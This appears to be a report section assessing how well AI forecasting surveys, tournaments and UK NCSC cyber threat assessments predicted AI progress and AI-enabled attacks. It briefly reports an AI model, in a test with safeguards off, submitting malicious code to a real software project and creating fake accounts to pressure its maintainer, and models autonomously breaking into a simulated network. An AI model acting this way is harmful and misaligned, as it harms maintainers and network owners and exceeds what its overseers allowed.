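The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids some of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute began it in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has more than 300 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, plus 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Most questions have a date and a measurable outcome.

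The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers the same 264 experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 and spring 2026, so the differences reflect changes of mind rather than changes in who answered. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 8 means an impact like electricity's. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases are small given that Mythos Preview was released during those nine months, so most panellists' long-term views seem to move slowly.

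A median forecast does not show how uncertain the panel is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and about half from the uncertainty each expert reports. Comparing only the experts' best guesses therefore misses about half the variation.

Experts can disagree widely. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous math problems. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least 81 percent, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30 percent or less. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician proved one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude's help, as Daily Sabah reported. Given that result, the median forecast has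 a Brier score of 0.16, the most optimistic quarter score 0.04 or better, and the least optimistic quarter score 0.49 or worse.

LEAP's fifth wave, published in February 2026, appears from the order of the institute's themes to be the one on security and geopolitics. One question relevant to intelligence work was when AI would forecast better than superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objects that the institute's short summary left out the panellists' doubts. Several wrote that the test compares new AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from 2024, that it relies heavily on weather, sports and financial data, and that with so many AI entries one will eventually win by luck. Good Judgment sells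 superforecasters' services, but its objection is based on the panellists' written reasons.

### Wave 9 on major risks

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth wave of a survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters see a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians, which is only roughly right, gives about 16 percent by 2031 for experts and 18 percent for superforecasters. The panel thought the most likely causes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. A transport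 accident would also count, so the question covers many events that would not change any strategic balance.

The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years at 0.08 percent by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid. By 2050, the estimates are 1 and 5 percent.

The cybercrime forecasts are the easiest to check. Panellists predicted the losses that victims would report to the FBI. Reported losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The last row of the table shows what losses would be if they kept growing at that rate.

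| Losses, billions of dollars | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow AI progress | 25 | 35 | 46 |
| Median expert, rapid AI progress | 31 | 50 | 70 |
| Growth of 2022 to 2025 continued | 27 | 43 | 87 |

Even with rapid progress, the median expert expects smaller losses in 2031 than recent growth alone would produce. Experts may have good reasons to think growth will slow, but their forecasts of total losses could easily be too low. The 52 percent gap between the rapid and slow cases in 2031 is a separate judgement about what AI adds, and it could be right even if both totals are wrong. The forecast for 2026 is already a quarter higher in the rapid case, although progress up to 2030 can hardly change losses in a year that was almost half over. Experts seem to have treated the assumption of rapid progress as evidence that AI is already doing more harm than it appears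 to be.

### An underestimate in programming

LEAP's experts have also repeated the error about dates. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, they predicted the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

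The experts were too cautious, but this case is weak evidence of how many years they were off. It would be a stretch to say that four or five years of progress arrived in a few weeks. A reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's article that the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. That score is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 15 to 58 percent. LiveCodeBench Pro also publishes new sets of problems, and under the question's rules a high score on one set counts even if later scores are lower. This makes it easier for a lucky score to qualify.

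Forecasters can also overestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a benchmark on which models scored lower than forecasters predicted, and suggests that the miss might be due to chance.

### Wording, and how summaries change it

IST's respondents and LEAP's experts answered questions about AGI at almost the same time in 2026. The median arrival date was 2032 for IST and 2050 for LEAP. LEAP's definition is much stricter. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. IST's definition requires only human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The samples differ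 too, so nobody can say how much of the 18-year gap comes from the wording, but a government that quoted either date without its definition would mislead its readers.

Governments may also act in ways that fall outside a forecasting question's terms. In Wave 9 the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50 percent chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order did not resolve the question because Anthropic had already released both models, but it did tell planners when Washington would step in.

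Summaries can introduce their own errors. LEAP asked panellists what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average expert answered 23 percent, which the institute first reported as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress. A predicted share of votes is not a probability, since a candidate whom everybody expects to get 55 percent of the vote is almost certain to win. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the mistake.

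The survey behind *AI and the Future of National Security* asked for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and the middle half of respondents answered between 15 and 75 percent. The Institute for Security and Technology's web page for the report also misstates this result, saying that 33 percent of respondents expected this to happen. The foreword to the full report is wrong to say that a majority of respondents rate the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, and 61 percent of them rated the risk that high, which is about 34 people, or less than a third of the sample.

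### Who answers, and how soon

A survey's median also depends on whom the organisers invite. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025 than people who expected it later. An organiser who recruits more of them will get forecasts of faster progress, even on narrow technical questions. Profession seems to matter much less. When LEAP's organisers compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, only 32 of 408 comparisons (about 8 percent) showed a statistically significant difference, not far above the 5 percent expected by chance. Recruiting a mix of occupations therefore won't do much to balance a panel's opinions about AI.

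These forecasts can be out of date by the time they are published. Models had passed the virology threshold before the biological study came out. IST began collecting answers at the end of April and published them in September. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 midway through the collection period, so early and late respondents were reacting to different models.

A ministry can avoid much of this by taking the date of a capability from the latest tests, using the survey only for the conditional judgement, and asking the same people again once the condition is met. Parry and colleagues did that within three months. The panellists' written reasons help to decide what to ask. In Wave 9, those who expected early restrictions on AI releases cited Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview as a sign that dangerous models had arrived. Those who expected late restrictions argued that companies' own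 restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than its release. A ministry can check those arguments against each new model, long before the outcome is known.

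## Forecasting tournaments and their resolved questions

Every question in a forecasting tournament has a deadline and a test for deciding the answer, unlike most questions in the practitioner survey. A minister may want to know whether rivalry with China is becoming more dangerous, but organisers first have to replace that with questions that public facts can settle. The questions they choose affect how accurate the forecasters later seem.

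### From a scenario to a number

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University developed a method for this on Foretell, a public forecasting platform it launched in June 2020 with *Introducing Foretell* (2020). Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) explain the method in *Future Indices* using three scenarios for 2025. They let two broad issues, tension between the United States and China and the fortunes of the American AI industry, each go up or down, and dropped one of the four combinations as unlikely after consulting experts. In the "Domestic & Securitized" scenario, tensions rise, the economy weakens and AI companies come to rely on defence money.

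Page and colleagues then listed the drivers that would precede each scenario and looked for measurable indicators of each driver. For tension between the two countries, they chose the value of bilateral trade, the number of O visas (for people of exceptional ability) issued to Chinese citizens, unfavourable public opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. Foretell's registered forecasters, about 1,000 people and mostly graduate students, saw the past values of each indicator and predicted the next ones.

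A forecast that trade will fall is not very informative if trade was falling already. Foretell therefore compared the crowd's forecast with a projection made only from past data:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − historical projection) / width of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval

The crowd forecast $505 billion in trade for 2021, $142 billion below the trend projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the projection's interval, $156 billion, gives trade a score of 0.9 in the direction of more tension. The other three indicators scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, and the average of all four was 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and airspace incursions only a tenth would raise the average to 0.8.

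The arithmetic is easy to check, but linking the indicators to the scenario requires judgement. The forecasts date from the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, which could reduce trade and visas without any change in relations between the two governments. The largest departure in the exercise, 5.2, was for remote software jobs. Page and colleagues did not calculate a score for each scenario, because with so few indicators this would have magnified errors without adding insight.

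After the first 16 questions of this kind had resolved, CSET thought the crowd might be able to predict when an indicator would depart from its trend. That ability would be very useful because projections from past data cannot predict such departures, but 16 questions are too few to show whether the crowd has it.

### An archive of 409 questions

In January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, a larger programme to support US government decisions, based at a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security. RAND and the software company Cultivate Labs took over INFER in February 2024 and relaunched it that September as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. According to *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview*, researchers used the initiative's forecasts in work on Russian disinformation before the German elections and on China's ability to make advanced chipmaking tools. In May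 2025 RAND still aimed to make the initiative the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025).

The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since closed. Its archive page gives no reason, so the closure is not evidence for or against the method. The platform published 409 questions and scored 298 of them. Some of the other 111 were unusable, and several questions on AI and security had deadlines after the closure. In January 2026, for example, the crowd gave an 85 percent chance that an American organisation would train a model with at least 10²⁷ computing operations before June 2027, and a 56 percent chance that a foreign one would. It also gave a 7 percent chance of an engineered epidemic among people, animals or plants before 2030. A platform can score a question only if it is still running when the question resolves, and planners most need questions that run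 for two or three years.

### Would a state's AI-enabled attack disrupt a G20 country?

On 19 December 2025 the initiative opened a question close to the concerns of a national security planner, *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). It covered disruption to critical infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts. The final crowd forecast was 4 percent, and the event did not happen.

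The full criteria run to more than a page. An attack had to meet all of these conditions before the deadline:

- AI played a substantial part in carrying it out, although credible reporting that called the attack "AI-assisted" or something similar was enough.
- A government agency, an established security company or a comparable body attributed it to a state or a state-linked group, with reasonable confidence.
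- It measurably disrupted infrastructure, for example through an outage of at least two hours or losses above $1 million.
- The disruption occurred in one of 19 listed countries. The EU belongs to the G20, but member states not on the list, such as Poland, did not count.

The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, describes coordinated cyberattacks on 29 December against renewable energy plants, a large heat and power plant and a manufacturing company in Poland. The attacks came ten days after the question opened, within its date range, but Poland was not on its list of countries.

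If the same attacks had struck Germany, which is on the list, the ruling would have been difficult. Attribution would probably have been the easy part, because the criteria required only a state-linked group, not agreement on which one. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* reports that CERT Polska linked the attackers' infrastructure to a group known as Static Tundra. The security company ESET instead blamed Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence.

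Whether the attack caused disruption is more debatable. According to Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland’s energy infrastructure*, electricity and heat kept flowing, but the attackers disabled communications and remote control at several sites. ESET, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiper Attack on Polish Power Grid Linked to Russia’s Sandworm*, knew of no successful disruption. The evidence that the attackers used AI is weaker still. CERT Polska suspected that someone had used a language model to write the core of one data-destroying program, but according to The Hacker News (2026), the attackers used that program against the manufacturer, not the power plants. A judge would have had to decide whether these were one attack or several, and whether using AI to write code beforehand counts as using AI in the attack.

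Some criteria make a "yes" easier than the headline suggests. A two-hour outage at one hospital could qualify, and so could a Ukrainian attack on Russian railways, because Russia is on the list. Other criteria exclude events that matter more. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in an espionage campaign. A repeat would not have counted, however much the group stole, because the question excluded espionage without disruption. The 4 percent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI-enabled attacks would become strategically significant.

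The forecast combines the chance of a disruptive state attack with the chances that AI plays a substantial and publicly reported part in it and that a credible attribution follows before July. Suppose a forecaster thought such an attack 80 percent likely, and put the chance of that AI role at 10 percent if it happened and the chance of attribution in time at 50 percent if both occurred. The forecast would be the product of the three, 4 percent. Someone who thought state hackers already used AI widely, but that this use was rarely detected, could give the same answer as someone who thought they hardly used it.

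The outcome is also very weak evidence of the crowd's accuracy. The chance of a "no" was 96 percent if the event's true probability was 4 percent, and 80 percent if it was 20 percent, so a "no" favours the lower figure by only 1.2 to 1. It would take 17 independent questions of this kind, all resolving "no", to favour the lower figure by more than 20 to 1.

### Four more questions from the archive

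In October 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a Chinese language model would reach the top three of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, within 12 months. The final forecast from 88 people was 30 percent. The initiative records that DeepSeek-R1 reached third place on 23 January 2025, less than four months into the period. The forecast's squared error was 0.49, but events with a 30 percent chance should happen fairly often, so this one doesn't show that the forecast was unreasonable.

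Another question from the same month was whether the Russian government would carry out a cyberattack on energy or transport in a NATO country that caused physical damage or casualties. In December 2025 the crowd put the chance at 5 percent over the following 18 months. Poland counts here because it belongs to NATO, but it is unclear whether the 29 December attack meets the criteria, since damaged firmware in a substation's equipment may not be physical damage.

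The same forecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the US would enact a federal law before 2026 that substantively regulated AI or authorised its regulation. Only weeks remained, and Congress usually takes much longer to pass a law, so the low probability mostly reflected the short deadline.

The oldest of the four dates from August 2021, when Foretell asked whether the US military would acknowledge within a year that it had used an autonomous drone to find and kill a person. The United Nations had reported that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone might have done this in Libya, but it was unclear whether a person had been controlling it. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive, only a statement by someone with authority to speak could resolve Foretell's question. The crowd's forecast was 0 percent in one month of late 2021. An administrator later voided the question. A "no" resolution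 would have shown only that the military had not acknowledged such a strike.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The archive has few questions that follow the same AI capability over several years, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has more. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

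Four of the resolved questions were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. Three covered the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

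| What happened by July 2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these are scored as yes-or-no events, the experts' mean Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. Both groups were too cautious, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts despite having the best general forecasting records.

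However, the four misses count for less than they appear to, because they are closer to one big mistake than to four separate ones. Anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve in general would be wrong on every test. The superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of all four happening only if the misses were independent.

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. The two groups' median forecasts for the cost of green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, were $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Adjusting all the technology forecasts towards faster progress to correct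 the error on AI would have made the climate forecasts worse.

Forecasters had already underestimated progress on MATH. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran in mid-2021. Professional forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7 percent by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20 percent extremely unlikely. The actual score was much higher. Their forecasts were too low again in a second contest for 2023. Steinhardt's own forecasts for that year were better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle. A good forecast was therefore possible with public information, at least after the first contest had shown that progress was faster than expected.

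### The AI 2025 survey

By the end of 2024, forecasters had several such surprises to learn from. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest ran a survey on the coming year's AI progress and kept answers from 421 people. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes the design. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was far more bullish about AI than the public. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the results.

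| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
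| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The second figure in two of the rows reflects OpenAI's o3, which was announced while the survey was open. The forecasts for mathematics and machine learning research were almost exactly right, and the one for software repairs was too high. Computer-use scores rose faster than expected. The largest error among the tests was on hacking, where the forecast was a rise of 27 percentage points and scores rose by 47.

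Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen forecasters gave and suggests two explanations for the miss on Cybench. Some forecasters judged by how hard the tasks seemed and didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. The second reason is specific to security and concerns what companies publish more than what models can do. If companies had withheld high scores, the forecast might have been right even though the published scores understated the models' capability.

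A general expectation of fast progress would also have helped on Cybench. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says they did particularly well on Cybench. But two of them had their worst results on RE-Bench and the third on SWE-bench Verified, in each case because they expected too much progress. Their success on Cybench therefore seems to reflect optimism about every test more than special insight into hacking.

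The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median respondent put the chance of a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity at 60 percent, and of a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks at 30 percent. OpenAI made both changes. A question on persuasion could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts make weapons of these kinds. That infers too much from a company's rating, because in the laboratory trial of 153 novices, models from the same year did not significantly help with the core tasks.

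### Questions whose answers may stay secret

Unlike companies that publish benchmark scores, nuclear powers have no reason to publish details of how they control their weapons. For *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked professional forecasters from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, whether the United States or China would build artificial neural networks into nuclear command and control by 2028. A network counted only if it was an essential component of a function such as target selection or protection against jamming. The median forecasts were 20 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China.

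Those figures are lower than the forecasters' chances that it would happen, because the question also required credible public reporting by January 2038. One forecaster's answer shows the difference:

| | Happens by 2028 | Becomes public by 2038, if it happens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | 35% | 21% |
| China | 70% | 15% | 10.5% |

This forecaster thought China was more likely than the United States to do it, but gave China half the probability of a "yes" that they gave the United States. An official who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that the forecaster thought the United States was more likely to do it.

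Silence would also tell the official very little. By the same forecaster's numbers, if nothing has come out about the United States by 2038, the chance that it used neural networks anyway is

(0.60 × 0.65) / (1 − 0.21) = 49 percent

For China the figure is 66 percent. Even after ten years, a "no" resolution would barely change this person's opinion, but the platform would score it as a miss for anyone who had forecast 60 or 70 percent.

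The forecasters saw the same problem in other questions. Some thought the United States and China might already have put armed, uncrewed vessels into service without any public report. They gave an 8 percent chance of a Chinese nuclear test by 2028, but generally believed the true chance was higher. Questions about declared policy are far easier to settle. Metaculus users gave a 78 percent chance that the next US Nuclear Posture Review would explicitly reserve decisions on nuclear use for humans, and the question resolved "yes" in October 2022. That result establishes what the government declared, but its systems may or may not follow that policy.

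### Skill, base rates or the choice of questions

Forecasters in these tournaments often underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but when they gave dramatic events low probabilities, those events often did not happen. This is only weak evidence that they understand the world better than they understand AI.

Some forecasters clearly have skill. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile. The median of many participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. RAND selected 50 top performers as "Pro Forecasters", and they consistently beat the rest of its crowd in 2024, so good records carry over to new questions.

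Individuals in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to continue the current trend. The median forecast was perhaps slightly better than the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly.

A good Brier score on unlikely events is weak evidence of skill. Suppose one in 20 questions about dramatic events resolves "yes". A forecaster who knows nothing about the individual cases and answers 5 percent every time scores 0.0475 on average, while one with perfect foresight scores zero. The gap is so small that an average over many such questions can look very good even if the forecaster can't tell which events will happen.

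The choice of questions pushes results on attacks and benchmarks in opposite directions. An attack has to meet every listed condition by a fixed date, so each added condition lowers the chance of "yes". A benchmark question is usually about the best score by any model, so one good result from any company is enough to raise the answer. Organisers also tend to pick tests on which models still have a lot of room to improve. Some of the contrast would therefore appear even if forecasters understood both subjects equally well.

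Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. The 2025 respondents were close on two tests out of five and too high on a third, perhaps because the survey attracted people who expected fast progress. They predicted that 2 percent of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. The safest correction for a planner is to start from the measured trend on a test and depart from it only with a reason. Some of the Cybench forecasters had no reason for departing from the trend.

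The base rate is the natural starting point for forecasting dramatic events, but it gives little reassurance. If a type of attack has not occurred in ten comparable half-years, the data are still consistent with a chance of up to 26 percent in the next one, at 95 percent confidence. The half-years also may not be comparable, because a base rate from the years before the latest AI models existed could be badly out of date. The G20 question closed five months before AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network.

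More forecasters would not solve the shortage of attacks to score forecasts against. AI systems have probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. They could answer thousands of questions cheaply, but their forecasts would still be scored against the same few attacks. Tournament organisers could instead ask about events that occur several times a year, such as AI-assisted intrusions that force a hospital or a utility to shut down a system. Forecasters would then be wrong often enough for their scores to show who is more accurate, and organisers would see a rise in the number of these events before the first national emergency.

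## Official cyber threat assessments and what followed

Intelligence agencies see attacks that never become public, so they have evidence that tournament forecasters lack, but they rarely publish forecasts with both a date and a stated probability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has published three such forecasts on AI and cyberattacks, in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. Enough time has passed to compare the first two with events.

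### The probability yardstick

The NCSC describes likelihood in its judgements using a scale from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British intelligence analysts. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) matches seven terms to approximate probability ranges.

| Term | Range |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
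| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent would look too precise. The percentage ranges assigned to the words have gaps, so an analyst who believes the chance is 22 percent must round up or down. Readers who don't know the scale will probably misread "realistic possibility" more often than the other terms, since it sounds like a small chance but means nearly even odds.

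Analysts can also rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is. Two events can both be judged "likely" even if one judgement rests on solid reporting and the other on a guess about technology. Neither of the NCSC's first two assessments gives confidence ratings, although they would have been useful for a subject that changes as fast as AI.

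### The forecast of January 2024

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. It also estimated how much AI would help three groups of attackers at each stage of an attack. Novices would gain most in writing deceptive messages, and every group would get better at sorting and stealing data. No group would gain much in lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network. The most capable states had a realistic possibility of building better malware with AI, because they might own enough existing malware to train a model.

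The NCSC called more advanced uses "unlikely to be realised before 2025", which was then eleven months away. It assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" in all of these judgements.

PHIA's standards encourage analysts to state the assumptions a judgement depends on and to understand what follows if they are wrong. The NCSC stated its assumption that there would be no breakthrough, and warned that one could affect malware and the discovery of unknown flaws. But a forecast that excludes the most dangerous case understates the overall risk. Suppose a breakthrough has a 20 percent chance, and advanced uses have an 80 percent chance with one and a 30 percent chance without. The overall chance of advanced uses is then 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40 percent, which moves the judgement from "unlikely" to "realistic possibility" on PHIA's scale.

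The assumption also makes the forecast harder to score. The NCSC's glossary defines transformative AI by its effect on society and gives artificial general intelligence as an example. Someone could argue that the reasoning models of late 2024 were a breakthrough, in which case most of the two-year forecast would no longer apply.

AI did help criminals, as expected. In March 2026, Gabbard (2026), the US Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate about an August 2025 extortion operation in which attackers used an AI tool to steal data from government, healthcare, emergency and religious organisations. The judgement about advanced uses also held, as far as outsiders can tell, since there is no public record of an advanced AI-run operation in 2024. The lack of a public record is weak evidence, because a state that had succeeded would have kept the operation secret.

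The forecast of little uplift in lateral movement looks worse. In November 2025, within the two-year period, Anthropic disclosed a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, probably including a good deal of the work inside victims' networks. This casts doubt on the NCSC's claim that even highly capable states would gain only minimally at this stage of an attack, though one campaign doesn't show how much attackers gained on average.

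### The forecast of May 2025

The second assessment, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, drops the assumption of no breakthrough and warns that "technical surprise is likely". The table compares its main judgements with the public record up to early December 2026.

| Judgement | Term | Record |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes intrusions more effective, and attacks more frequent and intense | Almost certain | Borne out on frequency |
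| AI helps attackers exploit known flaws, so attacks on unpatched systems increase | Almost certain | Ability borne out, increase open |
| More states and groups gain AI-enabled tools | Highly likely | Borne out |
| Skilled attackers get better at finding and exploiting unknown flaws | Highly likely | Probably borne out |
| AI improves existing methods rather than creating new ones | Highly likely | Borne out so far |
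| Technical surprise | Likely | Borne out |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag | Realistic possibility | Open |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | Strained |

The best evidence for the first judgement comes from the NCSC itself, which in November 2026 reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, attackers were misusing agent software built for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Some victims lost services and others suffered breaches. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, as Newsweek reported. The warning also supports the forecast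 of more frequent attacks, but it doesn't establish that the targets were damaged.

The NCSC had forecast more attacks through known flaws, on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. The autumn attacks don't fit that forecast. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explains that the attackers mostly guessed weak passwords and abused exposed interfaces, and did not need known, unpatched flaws. Tests do show that AI has the ability the NCSC expected. In July 2026, for instance, the best closed models took control of the target through about half of a set of 41 recent Chrome flaws. These tests don't show whether criminals now exploit such flaws more often. After researchers found serious flaws in the programming language PHP in October, the NCSC sent British organisations 110,000 notifications and alerts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief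 Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, but that figure counts warnings rather than attacks.

Access to AI hacking tools has clearly spread. UA.News names two penetration-testing agents, Artex and Cairn, that anyone can download free, and Folha de Pernambuco reports that attackers run such tools on cheap open models or buy model access from illegal resellers. The NCSC had expected most groups to repurpose available models. Even some Russian hackers working on intelligence tasks have been retraining open models instead of building their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

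There is less evidence about unknown flaws. United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers found an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and that they believe it was the first such exploit developed with AI. If they are right, skilled attackers have started to benefit from AI in the way the NCSC forecast, but one exploit is not enough to tell how much.

NCSC chief executive Richard Horne still says that AI has not produced new ways to attack. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found in widely used cryptography could become the first important exception, but neither company has reported hostile use of them. These findings were certainly a technical surprise, as was the jump in hacking ability with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. But such a broad warning was hard to get wrong over 19 months of AI progress.

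The judgement on fully automated attacks is the hardest to score, and three incidents test different parts of its wording.

- The espionage campaign was advanced but not fully automated, since people still did a tenth to a fifth of the work. It fits the NCSC's statement that skilled attackers would have to stay involved.
- The autumn attacks were heavily automated but not advanced.
- In July 2026, during an AISI test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI found that no harm resulted, so this was an autonomous attempt on a real target but hardly a complete attack.

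The strongest evidence against the judgement is AISI's Zero Energy simulation. Two OpenAI models solved it without human help in every completed run, although nobody was watching for intruders. The NCSC responded that such models could "perhaps likely" break into some real company networks, which is hard to reconcile with the judgement of "unlikely" a year and a half earlier.

Whether the forecast was wrong depends on what "development" and "to 2027" mean. "Development" of such attacks could mean that a model can carry one out, that an attacker has built a system to do so, or that a real victim has suffered one. There is public evidence only for the first. "To 2027" could mean until the start of that year or until its end. If the deadline is 1 January 2027, the forecast will probably prove correct under the second and third meanings of "development". A deadline at the end of the year would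 give attackers another year to turn what models did in the simulation into a real operation.

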